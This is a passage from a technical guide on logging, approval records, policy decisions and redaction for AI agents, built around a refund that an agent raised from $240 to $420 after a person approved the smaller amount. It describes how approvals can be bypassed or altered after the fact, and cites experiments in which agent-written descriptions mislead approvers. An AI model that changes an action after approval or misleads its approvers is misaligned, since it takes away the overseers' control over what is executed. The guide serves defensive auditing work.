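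The second precaution is to make additive changes wherever possible, because adding a field doesn't break rules that read the old ones. The company should never reuse a field's name for a new meaning or unit, and should add a new field instead. If `amount_minor` switched from cents to dollars, a rule that looks for values above 20000 would miss the $420 refund, and the field's name and type would still look correct.

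When a field name has to change, the refund company should write both the old and new fields for a while. OpenTelemetry supported this for an earlier change to web request names with a setting called `http/dup`, but its opt-in setting for generative AI doesn't write both versions. The company can get the same effect with the OpenTelemetry Collector, a service that receives telemetry, processes it and sends it on. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) uses the Collector to convert attribute names, because different sources can use different names for the same fact. To keep its old rules working, the company would copy the new field into the old one, converting the value `x_ai` back to `xai`.

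Double writing must continue until the new field has data for the longest period that any rule covers and the team has moved and tested its rules. For example, if the longest period is 30 days, for a rule that adds up an account's refunds, and the team then needs 14 days to move and test its rules, it can stop writing the old field after day 44. Both fields should be in the same event, because writing the event twice would double every total. The company also has to record the change, so that investigators searching last year's logs know to use the old name.

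The fourth precaution is to run the rules against sample events before each release. In the table, the updated rule reads the new field first, falls back to the old one, and gives a warning if it finds neither:

| Sample event | Correct result | Old rule | Updated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old name, `openai` | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| Old name, `xai` | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| New name, `openai` | No alert | No alert | No alert |
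| New name, `x_ai` | Alert | No alert | Alert |
| Neither name | Warning | No alert | Warning |

An outdated detection rule would pass a test that used only harmless events, because a rule that can't process an event also raises no alert. Each rule's tests therefore need at least one event that should trigger it, in every schema version still in use.

The samples should come from the new software running in a test environment. A developer who types them by hand may use the field names they expect, and the rule could then pass the test even if the software emits different names.

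Checking the telemetry against the conventions is useful but wouldn't replace these tests. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents add telemetry to agent frameworks. The agents check the results with Weaver, a tool that compares telemetry with the conventions, and engineers review the plan and the final code. The refund company's telemetry should pass such a check, because the new field name is correct and the fault is in the rule.

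A script can list the company's rules that use outdated names. It can compare each rule with the machine-readable notes that OpenTelemetry's code libraries attach to renamed attributes, which give the new name under `renamed_to`. The script won't catch a changed value such as `x_ai`. The registry also lists some fields, such as `gen_ai.prompt`, as removed with no replacement for now, so someone would have to redesign any rule that searched them.

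Outside suppliers can change names too. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public beta that sends traces of Claude-based agents directly to customers' monitoring tools. Customers don't control the release schedule for such telemetry, but they can run the sample tests every day on newly received events and raise an alert if a field their rules need becomes much less common.

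### Fixed fields for changing agents

A fixed schema makes rules simpler, makes missing data easier to find, and lets one rule cover several agents. But agents change quickly. According to Greptime, each of the five versions of OpenTelemetry's conventions from 1.37 to 1.41 changed the generative AI part. A team that has to wait for a new schema version before recording a new kind of action may record the action in the wrong category or leave it out.

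Microsoft's schema doesn't limit the values of `EventType`, because agents can perform a vast number of actions and agent technology is still evolving. Platforms can therefore log new actions immediately. But one platform might call a refund `refund_issued` and another `payment_reversed`, and a rule that looks for the first would miss the second. Analysts still have to learn each platform's vocabulary unless the parser also translates the values.

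Neither approach suits every field. A run, a principal, a tool and an outcome exist whatever the agent is doing, so the company can fix those names early. The arguments depend on the tool and will change with it. A sensible compromise is a small fixed core with separate extensions, each with its own version:

```
{
  "schema_version": "1.0",
  "event_type": "tool.finished",
  "run_id": "r-20931",
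  "tool_call_id": "tc-2",
  "tool_name": "issue_refund",
  "outcome": "succeeded",
  "refund": {
    "version": "2.1",
    "amount_minor": 42000,
    "currency": "USD",
    "destination": "card-ref-58"
  }
}
```

The team that owns the refund tool can add a field to the `refund` part without affecting rules for other tools. OpenTelemetry separates attributes for model providers in a similar way. Attributes that begin with `gen_ai.` apply to all providers, while `aws.bedrock.` attributes apply only to Amazon's service. The provider field indicates which provider-specific attributes to expect.

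Microsoft's schema has an `AdditionalFields` field for data that fits nowhere else, and the refund company could add one too. It is useful for storing unfamiliar data, but it is a poor basis for a detection rule because nobody has agreed on what the data will look like. A new tool that moves money should have a schema extension and sample events before it goes live.

Teams also have to coordinate their extensions. If the company adds a gift card tool, the rule that looks for many small credits has to add refunds and gift cards together, which works only if both extensions use the same name and unit for the amount. Once several tools need the same field, it belongs in the core.

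## Linking actions to approvals, policy decisions and verifier results

Even with a good schema, the refund company could record a complete approval event and a complete refund event without knowing whether the approval covered that refund. Many companies depend on this link between approval and action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval during a run. The paper argues that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval covers exactly the action that the system executes.

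### The records a refund leaves

A refund that needs approval goes through six steps:

| Step | Record | What ties it to the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed: the model asks for a refund | `tool.requested`, with the arguments and their digest | Run and span identifiers of the model call |
| Checked: the rule engine answers | `policy.decided` | Tool call identifier and digest |
| Approved: a reviewer answers | `approval.recorded` | Identifier of the policy decision, and the digest |
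| Executed: the harness sends the request | `tool.sent` | Identifier of the approval, and a digest calculated afresh from the outgoing request |
| Confirmed: the payment service pays | Ledger entry | Tool call identifier, stored as the payment's reference |
| Judged: a verifier checks the refund | `verifier.finished` | Identifiers of the payment and of each record examined |

A shared run identifier can't link an approval to a specific action, because it only shows which run each record belongs to. Suppose an agent proposes refunds of $240 and $420 in one run, and a person approves only the $240 refund. All the records contain the same run identifier, r-20931, so a search for runs with a large refund and an approval would return this run and make both refunds look approved.

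A tool call identifier separates the two refunds, but it doesn't reveal a change to the amount after approval if the identifier stays the same. Kodathala and colleagues found that current software allows such changes. They audited ten agent runtimes (the libraries and programs that run agents) and could measure the link between approval and action in eight approval mechanisms. Three executed only what the person had approved. In four, another part of the system could change the action after approval. In the eighth, only someone who could write to the stored session could do so. LangGraph and Agno, for example, execute whatever arguments the saved state contains when a run resumes. The mechanisms behave this way by default, and a careful team can close several of the gaps.

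*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes a single certificate for each action, covering the authority, the approval and the evidence after execution. One reason is that the same action can appear as a shell command in one system and a tool call in another. A certificate would be easier to give the account owner than six records, but the company would still need the separate records to build it, because the six steps happen at different times and in different systems.

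### A digest of the exact action

The digest in the table is a hash of the action itself. The harness takes the tool's name and the arguments that determine the effect, writes them in a standard form and hashes the result with SHA-256. For a $240 refund, the standard form might be:

```
{"amount_minor":24000,"currency":"USD","destination":"card-ref-58","tool":"issue_refund"}
```

If the amount changes to 42000, the digest changes completely. Without a standard form, two programs can write the same data with different spacing or field order and get different digests. RFC 8785 specifies the field order, spacing and number format.

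Decimal numbers can still cause hash mismatches. Kodathala and colleagues tested a Microsoft toolkit that formats decimals as Python does, and three of five sample values would have produced a different hash in a checker written in another language. Such a mismatch would block a valid action rather than allow an invalid one, but the company avoids the problem by recording whole cents.

Normalising should remove differences in how an argument is written but keep every difference in what it does. Kodathala and colleagues convert email addresses to lower case and file paths to absolute paths, and they reject any argument that the tool's schema doesn't list. They also reduce web addresses to scheme, host, port and path, which is safe only if nothing after the path changes what the request does.

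Some proposed hashes leave out the action's arguments. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, links the records of two rule engines with a hash of the agent, the type of action, the permission it needs and the time. The hash helps an investigator find both engines' records of one check. It can't be used to detect a changed amount, because refunds of $240 and $420 by the same agent with the same timestamp would have the same hash.

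European rules for remote payments already link an approval to its transaction by requiring the code that a payer enters to be specific to the amount and the payee. Changing either makes the code invalid.

Even a digest of all the arguments can miss a substitution. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) points out that an approval covering the principal, tool, arguments and scope doesn't prevent substitutions that change no recorded field. For example, `card-ref-58` might point to a different card by the time the refund goes out, or someone might edit a script after a person approved running it by name. The company can reduce this risk by including a fingerprint of the card or a hash of the script in the digest.

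### What the approval record needs

The approval for the disputed refund might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Approval and policy decision | a-314, answering d-881 |
| Approver | employee-27, signed in with a passkey |
| Action digest | 5b07... |
| Text on the approver's screen | Refund $240.00 to card-ref-58 |
| Source of that text | Approval service, template 3, built from the arguments |
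| Asked and answered | 14:02:18 and 14:02:56 |
| Answer | approved |
| Valid until | 14:17:18 |
| Permitted uses | 1 |

The text shown to the approver needs its own field because it may be only the agent's description of the action. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 language models the same requests in two forms, the agent's description and a card built by trusted software from the real arguments. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw the description and 98% when they saw the card. They also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, compared with none when they saw the description. Most of those refusals cited placeholder text in the test material, and without them the rate would have been 2%.

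The study has no data on human approvers. In a separate test with simulated approvers, misleading descriptions succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw only the agent's text and 3% of the time when the approver saw the card. The card did not help when the approver believed the agent's explanation, which also appeared on the card. Removing the explanation from the card reduced the success rate to 5%. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the agent wrote any part of what the approver read.

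The stored text is also needed to detect a mismatch between what the screen showed and what the digest covered. If the screen showed $240 but the digest covered $420, the approved and executed digests would still match, and only comparing the text with the arguments would reveal the error.

The approval service should save this record before the harness sends the refund, and the refund shouldn't go out if saving fails. TYPO3's *Fail-closed approval audit and turn binding* (2026), a design record from a software project, describes how the software logged a warning and continued when it failed to save an approval, so a destructive tool call could run with no record of who had approved it. The project also checked the reviewed digest in only one of its interfaces.

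The account owner may not trust records that the company controls. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another individual IETF draft, proposes a signed receipt for one exact action that people can check outside the company's systems. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes and judged that none produces an approval record an outsider could verify. A passkey signs the digest, but the device doesn't display what it is signing, so the signature proves only that employee-27's device approved digest 5b07. The company still has to prove that the screen showed $240.

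### The policy record and how to recompute a decision

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source rule engine that can log every decision. According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, each entry can contain a decision identifier, the revision of the rules, the input, the result, the identifiers of the rules that matched and the trace identifier. Rule identifiers appear only if the people who wrote the rules assigned them. For the refund, the company could record:

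```
decision      d-881
rules         refund-rules, revision 7
matched rule  refund-over-200
input         amount_minor 24000, currency USD, destination card-ref-58
digest        5b07...
result        require_approval
enforced by   payment gateway, which held the call
```

The last line describes a separate fact because a rule engine only returns a decision, and another component has to enforce it. In a proof-of-concept design, Microsoft separates the decision point from the enforcement point, a gatekeeper that runs before any tool call. Elsewhere, Microsoft complains that enforcement in agent systems is scattered and specific to each framework. If the log doesn't name the component that held or released the call, an investigator who finds a "deny" followed by a payment can't tell which component failed.

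The log should include denials as well as approvals, so that a run in which the agent was denied and then got around the rule on a retry doesn't look normal. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a proposal from a banking standards group, logs both.

With a full record, someone can recompute the decision months later:

1. retrieve revision 7 of the rules;
2. run it on the logged input;
3. supply any outside information that the engine used at the time;
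4. compare the new result with the logged one.

OPA supports the third step by saving the results of functions that may return something different next time, such as a web request to a fraud service. Styra's commercial software for managing OPA can replay a logged decision under the old rules to check whether the original result was correct. It can also run the same input against the current rules to show what the decision would be now.

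Recomputation fails if any of the material is missing. The company may have deleted revision 7, or kept only a digest of the input. Someone can use a digest to confirm an input obtained elsewhere, but the engine can't run on the digest itself. OPA also discards its saved outside results when an entry would be too large, discards whole entries above a set rate, and omits decisions the company has configured it to drop.

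Masked inputs are more dangerous because they can produce a wrong decision without an error. Suppose the rule for refunds is "require approval if the amount is above 20000" and the company removed the amount from the log for privacy. In OPA's language, a rule doesn't match if it compares a missing value, so the replay could conclude that the refund needed no approval. OPA lists the fields it erased or changed in each log entry, and a replay program should check that list before replaying the entry.

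When a decision depends on earlier events, the recorded input needs to include them. Tallam gives the example of an agent that may generally send data outside the company, but not after it has read confidential material in the same session. If the refund rule used a customer's total for the month, the input would have to include that total as it stood at 14:02:17. Tallam's rule engine can also modify an action or narrow the agent's permissions. If it cut a refund from $240 to $200, the company would need the digests from before and after the change.

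A recomputed result that matches the log shows that the engine evaluated its input correctly, but the input itself may have been false. The engine should therefore calculate the digest from the input it received, so that if a harness submitted $24 for a $240 refund, the digest wouldn't match the refund.

### A published example of a linked entry

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, print one audit entry that brings many of these links together. In the example, an agent reads a project's settings file to find out which testing tool the project uses:

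| Part of the entry | What it contains | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Session, user, model and agent version | Who asked, and which software ran |
| Plan | Step identifier, a hash of the user's request, and the number of changes to the plan since the user approved it | Why the agent made the call, and whether its plan had moved on |
| Tool call | Tool, arguments and their hash | What the agent asked for |
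| Permission | Whether the call was within scope, and the time left | Whether the permission was still valid |
| Data flow | Labels for trusted and untrusted data, and the step that used the result next | Where information came from and went |
| Policy decision | Policy name, version, answer and a hash of the context | Which rules allowed the call |
| Outcome | Status, hash of the output and side effects | What happened |

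The entry is a proposal. Chen and colleagues describe their examples as illustrative and not validated in production, and they warn against treating them as ready to deploy.

The entry would need several additions before anyone could use it to settle the refund dispute. It includes the number of changes since the user's approval but doesn't identify that approval or give its digest. It names the policy version but not the rule that matched or the component that enforced the decision. The policy record has only a hash of the context, so nobody could recompute the decision without finding the context elsewhere. The entry also lacks a verifier result. Some of these omissions are reasonable for an entry about reading one file, which needed no approval.

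### Recording a verifier's judgement

A verifier can check the process or the outcome. The disputed refund might pass an outcome check because the money reached the card, but it would fail a process check because no approval covered the payment. A single `passed` field would hide that disagreement, so agent-axiom lists the process and outcome scores separately, along with the cause of any failure and the version of the criteria.

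The process check might produce this record:

```
verifier   refund-approval-check, version 2.3
judged     process
criterion  an unexpired approval has the same digest as the refund
evidence   tool.sent for tc-2, approval a-314, payment p-77310
result     failed
reason     digest mismatch
```

The evidence field helps readers judge how far to trust the result. This verifier read the payment ledger, so its result doesn't rest on the harness log alone. The version matters because a stricter test can produce more failures even when the agent hasn't changed.

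A model's verdict can be wrong, whereas comparing two digests always gives the same answer. Suppose a model matched the better figures from the approval experiment, catching 98% of violations and wrongly flagging 2% of compliant refunds. If 10 of 1,000 large refunds broke the rule, the model would correctly flag about 10 refunds and wrongly flag about 20, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. With each verdict, the company should record which model gave it, the model's instructions and its error rate on test cases. It should use a model only for questions that a fixed check can't answer, such as whether the agent misled the customer.

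Sometimes nobody can give a verdict yet, for example after the payment service times out. agent-axiom has a separate field for this, `side_effect_unknown`. The verifier should record `undecidable` and list the missing evidence. If the ledger later shows the payment, the company should add a new event that refers to the original instead of changing the original, because staff may have acted on the uncertainty in the meantime, for example by sending the refund again.

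A verifier that crashes has given no verdict, so the telemetry should record its result as `not_run`. If the company counted crashes as passes, a verifier that crashed on every run would have a 100% pass rate.

### The $420 refund, with full records

If the company had kept these records on the day of the dispute, they might have looked like this, with invented and shortened digests:

```
14:02:17  tool.requested     tc-2   $240   digest 5b07
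14:02:17  policy.decided     d-881  require_approval    digest 5b07
14:02:18  run.paused         waiting for an answer on tc-2
14:02:56  approval.recorded  a-314  screen showed $240  digest 5b07
14:02:57  run.resumed
14:03:03  model.finished
14:03:03  tool.requested     tc-2   $420   digest c19e
14:03:04  tool.sent          tc-2   $420   digest c19e  approval a-314
14:03:05  payment p-77310    $420   reference tc-2
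```

The 47 seconds in the original trace contained an approval and a model call that the trace didn't show, because the code that resumes paused runs created no span for it. While the run was waiting, the person in the chat wrote that the order had cost $420. When the run resumed, the model increased the refund amount. The harness should have treated this as a new request, but it kept the identifier tc-2, skipped the policy check and sent the larger refund under the old approval.

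The company can now tell the account owner that an employee approved $240 and nobody approved $420. The refund broke the company's rule, and the "approved" entry in the old log referred to the $240. The employee did nothing wrong, since the screen showed $240. The fault was in the harness, which let the agent change a request after approval.

The company still has to find out whether someone else was using the customer's account.

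A check at the payment gateway would also have prevented the payment. Kodathala and colleagues' reference system stores the action the person approved and executes only that version. If the agent resubmits the call with a different digest, the system reports a mismatch and runs nothing.

### A query for every mismatch

Once the harness and the approval service store digests, the company can search for similar cases. This query assumes a table of sent requests and a table of approvals:

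```
SELECT s.run_id, s.tool_call_id, s.amount_minor,
       a.approval_id, a.screen_text
FROM tool_sent AS s
LEFT JOIN approvals AS a
       ON a.approval_id = s.approval_id
WHERE s.tool_name = 'issue_refund'
  AND (s.amount_minor <= 20000) IS NOT TRUE
  AND (    a.answer = 'approved'
       AND a.action_digest = s.action_digest
       AND s.sent_at BETWEEN a.answered_at AND a.valid_until
      ) IS NOT TRUE;
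```

The query returns each refund above $200 unless it has a positive answer, a matching digest and an approval that was valid when the harness sent the request. `LEFT JOIN` keeps refunds that have no approval at all. `IS NOT TRUE` keeps rows with missing values. The disputed refund would appear as:

```
run_id   tool_call_id  amount_minor  approval_id  screen_text
r-20931  tc-2          42000         a-314        Refund $240.00 to card-ref-58
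```

The query depends on an accurate digest in `tool_sent`. A faulty harness could log the approved digest but send a different request, so the gateway should calculate the digest from the request it receives. The company should also run a version of the query that starts from the payment ledger and compares its amounts and destinations with the approvals, because a refund missing from the harness log has no row in `tool_sent`.

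### Standing approvals and automatic reviewers

An employee who approves a whole session hasn't agreed to any particular refund. Asking about each refund separately avoids this problem, but an employee who has to answer fifty similar requests may stop reading them.

A standing approval with limits is a workable compromise. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, the approval fixes every argument except those it explicitly allows to vary within a limit, such as an amount up to a cap. The recipient and account must stay fixed, and the approval has an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total. The company would record those limits once, then log each refund with the standing approval's identifier and the running total. The query has to check these refunds against the limits, because the digests will differ whenever the amount does.

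Standing approvals also make a careless answer riskier, because it covers later actions too. In one simulated attack on an approver who sometimes approved without reading, the success rate rose from 30% to 70% when the approver could give standing permission.

Some companies let a model approve actions. The record of each approval should contain the model's name and version, its instructions and the text it received, and should never name an employee as the approver. If a company says that a person approves large refunds but a model approved one, the company's statement is false, even if the model made the right decision.

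Changing the model also changes how well the safeguard performs. With the trusted card, the 15 models in the experiment caught 90% to 100% of harmful requests but refused 0% to 39% of harmless ones. Four models gave a total of 33 unusable answers. A provider's content filter blocked 19 of these, and another 10 came from a model that ran out of tokens while reasoning. After an unusable answer, the refund should stay blocked and the log should record `no_answer`, because recording a refusal would imply that the model had judged the request.

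### Retries and late answers

A retry after a network failure can use the original approval if the digest and tool call identifier are the same and only the attempt number changes.

The approval service should mark an approval as used in its own storage, outside the run's saved state. In five of the mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues tested, restoring an earlier state of the run and resuming it let an action execute twice under the same approval, because the restored state still showed the approval as unused. The company can find such cases by comparing the number of payments made under each approval with the number of uses permitted.

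The safest order is to mark the approval as used just before sending the request. A crash between the two steps leaves a used approval and possibly no refund, which staff can resolve from the ledger. In the reverse order, a crash could leave the approval unused and allow a second refund.

The time allowed for answering an approval request varies widely. A sample policy from Chen and colleagues denies the action if nobody answers within 30 seconds, whereas Cairnloop, a small open-source package for controlling tool calls, waits 48 hours by default. Each request should have a deadline, and the approval should have a separate limit on how long the agent may use it.

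An answer that arrives after the deadline should still be logged as `late`, but it shouldn't release the refund. If the customer still wants the money, the harness can send a new request with a new identifier. The approval service should judge lateness by its own clock, because the clock on the approver's computer may be wrong. After a long wait, the harness should also repeat the policy check before it pays and log the second decision, since the rules or the customer's total may have changed.

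### Emergency overrides

The company may occasionally need to pay without an approval. For example, a manager may decide to release urgent refunds if the approval service fails on a busy day.

The log should store an override as its own type of event. The event should record the manager's identity, the reason, the rule the manager set aside, the digest of each refund and an expiry time. The policy decision stays as `require_approval`, because the engine returned that result. If the company rewrote it as `allow`, or logged the manager's decision as an ordinary approval, the refund would look as if it had followed the normal rule.

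Each override also needs a later review by someone other than the manager, with a deadline and a recorded result. The mismatch query should keep returning these refunds. A second column can mark the rows that have an override, so staff can deal with the unexplained refunds first and still see how often managers bypass the rule.

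## Redacting sensitive content while keeping records useful

To learn why the agent raised the refund from $240 to $420, the company had to read what the person in the chat wrote during the pause. But a log that includes chat messages also contains details such as customers' illnesses and home addresses. Redaction means removing or hiding such content, so that not everyone who can search the log can read customers' private messages. If the company redacts too much, though, it can't explain the refund.

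### How sensitive data gets into agent logs

Suppose the customer opens the chat with "I was in hospital and couldn't return it in time. Call me on 212-555-0147." The harness resends the conversation, including this message, with every later model call. The disputed run had four model calls, so a log of full model inputs would hold at least four copies of the message.

Tool arguments can contain secrets. For example, a coding agent may find a password in a settings file and include it in a command. Tool results often contain more than the agent needs. `lookup_account` may return a customer's whole record when the agent needs only one order, and a document search may return a confidential contract.

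The model's written reasoning can repeat sensitive content. If the model writes "the customer was in hospital, so a late return is reasonable", deleting the original message still leaves the health information in the log.

Traces can also reveal a company's own methods, such as formulas and thresholds. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) measured how much of a private skill others could copy from an agent's traces. Raw traces scored 44.7% to 67.1%, while selectively rewritten traces scored below a baseline with no access to the skill and still held the audit evidence.

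### Why free text is hard to clean

A field named `phone` holds a phone number, so one rule can redact it. Free text is harder to redact because a customer may write the number in words, split it across two messages or describe an illness without naming it.

Detectors' results depend heavily on the test. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compared several detectors on one sample task, turning a résumé into a profile. Regular expressions, which search for fixed patterns, caught 88.9% of the personal data but missed every name that wasn't supplied in advance. Presidio, an open-source detector that combines such patterns with a language-analysis model, caught all the personal data.

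Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, set a much harder test, with 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. These are the results for three of the five detectors:

| Detector | Most sensitive items found | Partial mentions found |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 84% |

The most sensitive items include medical information, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth. Partial mentions include "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an identity number. A detector must identify both the text and its type correctly to score, so a redactor that removed everything the detector flagged might leak somewhat less than these figures suggest.

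A detector with 77% recall still misses 23% of sensitive details. If a conversation contains five such details and the detector's chance of catching each is independent, it will catch all five only about 27% of the time. Using a hosted model as the detector also sends the personal data to another company.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) describes preparing a public set of agent traces by using tasks without personal user data, filtering the traces automatically and then inspecting each one by hand. A support team with thousands of runs a day can't inspect every trace, so it should keep customers' free text out of the searchable log and use detectors of sensitive content only as a second check.

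### What a coding agent logs by default

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can send telemetry to a customer's own monitoring system. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, as of October 2026 it leaves out most content unless the customer turns it on:

| Setting | With the setting off | What turning it on adds |
|---|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | Prompt length | Prompt text |
| `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | Response length | Response text |
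| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Tool type, outcome, duration and size | Commands, file paths, other arguments and error messages |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | No tool output | File contents and command output, in traces |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | No model requests or responses | The whole conversation, including system instructions |

Suppose a developer rejects a shell command at 14:02 and the agent runs another at 14:03. With these settings off, an investigator can see one rejection and one success, both labelled `Bash`, but not the commands themselves, so they can't tell whether the second command did what the developer had just refused. Tools on servers that the customer added all appear as `mcp_tool`, so a query to a customer database looks the same as a calendar lookup.

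When tool details are on, the log contains commands and any passwords in them. Anthropic advises customers to enable this only if the system receiving the telemetry is approved to hold such content. Logging raw bodies creates a second copy of source code and customer data, which the customer then has to secure, control access to and eventually delete.

Turning on prompt text also turns on response text unless the customer sets the response option to 0. Even at the fullest settings, Claude Code records a tool's output only if the call returns without an error, and it always removes the model's extended thinking from raw bodies. In July 2026, reviewers needed the agents' reasoning to tell the agents' motives apart.

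Most companies can reasonably turn on tool details, send them to a restricted system and leave raw bodies off. They have to decide before an incident, because turning on a setting afterwards doesn't recover earlier commands.

### Five ways to remove or hide a value

The refund company could treat the phone number 212-555-0147 in any of these ways:

| Method | What remains in the log | Searches and joins that survive |
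|---|---|---|
| Drop | A marker | None on this value |
| Mask | `***-***-0147` | A search for the last four digits, which several customers may share |
| Replace with a token | `ph-5d0c` | Exact matches, counts and joins with other records that use the same token |
| Encrypt | Unreadable data | None without the key, and all of them after decryption |
| Store elsewhere | Reference `c-7718` | Joins on the reference, and full searches inside the restricted store |

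Dropping suits passwords and keys, because an investigator rarely needs the secret itself.

Masking all but the last four digits of a number still lets a person confirm it, but those digits are a poor key for joining records. Among a million customers with evenly spread numbers, about 100 share any given four-digit ending.

A token is a consistent stand-in for a value. The company can count refunds per token but can't search by area code or find similar spellings. As with action digests, the company must first convert values to a standard form, so that "(212) 555-0147" and "2125550147" get the same token.

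Ordinary encryption gives a different result each time it encrypts the same value, so a reader without the key can't match records by that value. It suits short values that a few people occasionally need to read.

References work best for long text such as chat messages. OpenTelemetry recommends them in production when content is sensitive or telemetry volume is a concern, because the content can then have separate access controls. Its conventions don't yet define a common way to record them. Claude Code can write full model requests and responses to files and put only each file's path in the telemetry. Like log entries, those files should leave the agent's machine promptly.

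### Reversing a hashed phone number

A plain hash is a tempting way to make tokens, since nobody can calculate the phone number directly from it. But there are only 10^10 ten-digit numbers. An attacker can hash each one and compare the results with the log. At a billion hashes a second, trying them all takes:

10^10 ÷ 10^9 = 10 seconds

The same weakness affects other short or predictable values. Claude Code can export a hash of a company's settings, but only if the company opts in, because someone could recover a short policy by hashing guesses. If the refund company hides a refund's amount but leaves the action digest, a reader who knows the other fields can recover the amount by trying every value up to $1,000, which takes only 100,000 hashes. So when the company removes the amounts from a shared copy of the log, it also needs to remove or replace the digests.

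A keyed hash, such as HMAC, combines the value with a secret key, so an attacker can't test guesses without the key. An attacker who gets the key can still run the ten-second search, so the key should stay inside a separate service that issues tokens. That service also has to limit requests, because anyone who can request unlimited tokens can use them to test guesses.

Changing the key limits the damage from a theft but breaks joins across periods. Suppose the company changes its key on October 1, and one customer receives $120 in small credits in late September and another $120 in early October:

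```
token     credits
u-6f20    $120     September key
u-b913    $120     October key
```

A rule that flags customers who receive more than $200 in 30 days misses this customer, who received $240. The company can avoid this by recording both the old and new tokens for the first 30 days after the key change. For older records, a restricted service that keeps the previous keys can translate one token into another.

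### Testing redacted traces

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, measured how useful redacted traces remained and what they revealed. The main test had 240 runs of synthetic data workflows, 210 with a planted fault, such as selecting the wrong customer's records. One program read each redacted trace and proposed a repair, and the researchers reran the workflow to check whether the output was correct. Another program searched the same trace for the requested customer's identity.

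| Trace | Correct output after repair (of 210) | Customer's full identifier or email exposed (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Unredacted | 210 | 240 |
| Regular expressions | 140 | 163 |
| Presidio | 184 | 235 |
| Counts and other metadata only | 115 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 |
| Tokens that change with each run | 210 | 0 |

Twenty of the 210 faulty runs produced correct output without repair. The regular expressions often removed the identifiers needed to notice a wrong customer but left others in encoded email addresses, tool arguments and unlabelled data. Even where no full identifier remained, fragments could narrow the search, and the program identified the right customer from 32 candidates in 225 of 240 runs.

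A comparison fact is the result of a check that trusted software makes before redaction, such as "none of these records belong to the requested customer". Tokens are more flexible because they leave the comparison to the reader, so nobody has to choose the comparisons in advance. When the researchers tried a second, independently written repair program on 42 other faulty runs, it produced correct output in all 42 with tokens and in 39 with comparison facts.

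In 97 of the 240 runs, an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer under every redaction method, so the zeros in the table don't mean that the traces were anonymous. Removing selected counts from the comparison-fact version stopped this attack without losing any of the original program's repairs. Xu and colleagues wrote the token method for the same identifier formats that their search program recognised, so the method could do worse on real data in other formats.

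Amounts and times in a refund log could identify people. Someone who knows that a neighbour received $420 at 14:03 can find the entry even if it identifies the neighbour only by a token.

### Redacting at the source or in the pipeline

The company should redact sensitive content before logs reach storage, which AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* calls "the only reliable place to do it". It can redact in the harness or in the pipeline that carries telemetry to the log store.

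If the harness redacts sensitive text, that text never enters the telemetry stream. OpenTelemetry lets a hook inside the application change content or upload it elsewhere before the software records it on a span. Where a tool supports such a hook, the hook should run even for traces the company isn't sampling. The disadvantages are that every agent needs current rules, and that a faulty rule can destroy content before anyone else has a copy.

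Redacting in a pipeline lets the company update its rules in one place, but the original text has already crossed the network and may remain in a queue. Pipeline rules can also fail when fields change. For example, Claude Code 2.1.287 added a `prompt_text` field that repeats the contents of `prompt`. If a customer has prompt logging on, a rule that deletes only `prompt` will let the full text through after the upgrade.

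The delay that redaction adds is rarely a good reason to skip it. In *Redacting Personal Data*, the fastest detector that caught everything took a median of 13.48 milliseconds, compared with 9,120 milliseconds for the model call.

The refund company should check for sensitive content in both the harness and the pipeline. The harness can drop secrets and send free text to the restricted store, while the pipeline scans what remains and raises an alert if it finds any sensitive content. If the harness's redaction software fails, the harness should still log the fixed fields and send the text only to the restricted store, so that the failure doesn't leak the message or lose the record of the event.

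### Marking what was removed

Redaction adds another possible meaning to an empty field, so each redacted value should leave a marker:

```
"customer_message": {
  "state": "moved",
  "reason": "free_text",
  "rule": "support-redaction 3.2",
  "length": 74,
  "content_ref": "c-7718",
  "commitment": "9e41..."
}
```

Other states would include `dropped`, `masked`, `truncated` and `not_captured`. If the company later discovers that version 3.2 left phone numbers in place, it can find every record that version processed. Claude Code's marker, `<REDACTED>`, shows that a response existed but doesn't identify a rule.

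Queries must treat redacted values as unknown. If the signed-in customer and the account that the agent looked up both appear as `[REDACTED]`, a simple comparison will treat them as equal, even if the agent opened someone else's account.

### Sealing a record that may need redaction later

A company sometimes has to delete content it has already logged, for example because a customer has a legal right to have it deleted. If the content is part of an event in a hash chain, deleting it changes the event and breaks the chain, just as tampering would.

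The solution is to put a commitment in the event instead of the message. A commitment is a hash of the message and a salt, which is a random value generated for that message alone:

```
c   = SHA-256(salt || message)
e_7 = the event's fixed fields and c
h_7 = H(h_6 || e_7)
```

The message and salt go into the restricted store. To delete the message later, the company erases both and adds a new event with the reference, the reason, the rule version and the person who authorised the removal. The original event doesn't change, so the chain remains valid. A verifier can then distinguish four cases:

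| Message in the store | Removal event | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Present and matches the commitment | None | Unchanged |
| Present but doesn't match | Any | Someone altered the message or salt |
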